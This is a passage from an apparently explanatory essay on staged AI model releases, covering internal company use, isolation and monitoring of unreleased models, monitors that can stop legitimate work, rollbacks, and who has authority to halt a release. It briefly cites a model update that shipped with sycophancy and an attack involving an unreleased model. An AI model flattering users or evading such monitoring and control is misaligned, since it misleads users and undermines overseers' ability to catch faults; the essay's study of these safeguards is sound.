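Dependence on a single model is a form of tight coupling, because the customer has no slack if the model becomes unavailable. A customer can reduce this dependence by keeping a second model or a manual procedure ready and practicing the switch. The developer can keep the previous version running. Both precautions cost money, even in years when nothing goes wrong.

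### Use inside the company

A staged release begins when the first outsider gets the model, but by then the developer's own staff and agents have usually been using it for some time. No release schedule could have contained the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of it. Ziosi and colleagues observe that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, that outsiders know very little about how companies decide to do this, and that there may be few rules for these decisions.

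Developers may also rely on unreleased models to build the next ones. Axios reported that Astra was the first OpenAI model to have other models play a significant role in supervising its training. A fault in a supervising model could therefore affect its successor before either reaches customers.

OpenAI now requires a new model of this class to pass an alignment test before staff can use it, isolates such models more strictly, and monitors everything they do. In effect, the company's own staff are the first stage of a release. Ziosi and colleagues report that some researchers want to go further and borrow rules from laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens or develop new reactors, where experiments need permission whether or not anyone plans to sell a product.

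### Safeguards that become part of the problem

Software safeguards can cause trouble, as backups in a nuclear plant can. Falcon was itself a safeguard, and one of the faults behind the 2024 crashes was in the program meant to check its updates. OpenAI warns that the monitoring software for Astra may slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and tasks that take a long time. For customers who reach the model through their own software, a flagged task stops. If another company's system depends on the result, a false alarm at OpenAI causes a failure at that company.

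Developers should therefore remove connections first, such as an agent's internet access, and monitor those that must remain. They should also practice rollbacks before they need one, since an untested procedure may fail, as OpenAI's automatic stop did in September.

### Somebody still has to stop

Software can stop some releases without human approval. For example, a program can cancel a release if the new version crashes 1 percent of computers in the first stage. This works because engineers can define a crash in advance. No program could have canceled the GPT-4o update this way, because OpenAI had no measure of sycophancy. It had only the unease of a few experienced testers, and someone had to decide whether that was enough reason to stop the release.

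Safety culture matters most at this point. Staff have to be willing to report vague doubts, and managers to act on them even when the numbers look good and customers are waiting. Who has the power to stop a release also matters. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra voluntarily, whereas Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 because a government ordered it to. The order shows that an outside authority can stop a release within hours, but not that it will choose well.

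A company can settle part of the decision before the release, as with an error budget. It can write down which results would stop the next stage and give named people the right to halt it on their own. It can also have the old version return automatically unless someone approves going further, so that anyone who wants to proceed has to justify it. These rules cannot list every warning sign in advance, so one has to cover doubts that nobody can yet measure. Under such a rule, a tester's remark in April 2025 that the model felt slightly off might have delayed the update's release to 500 million people until somebody found out why.
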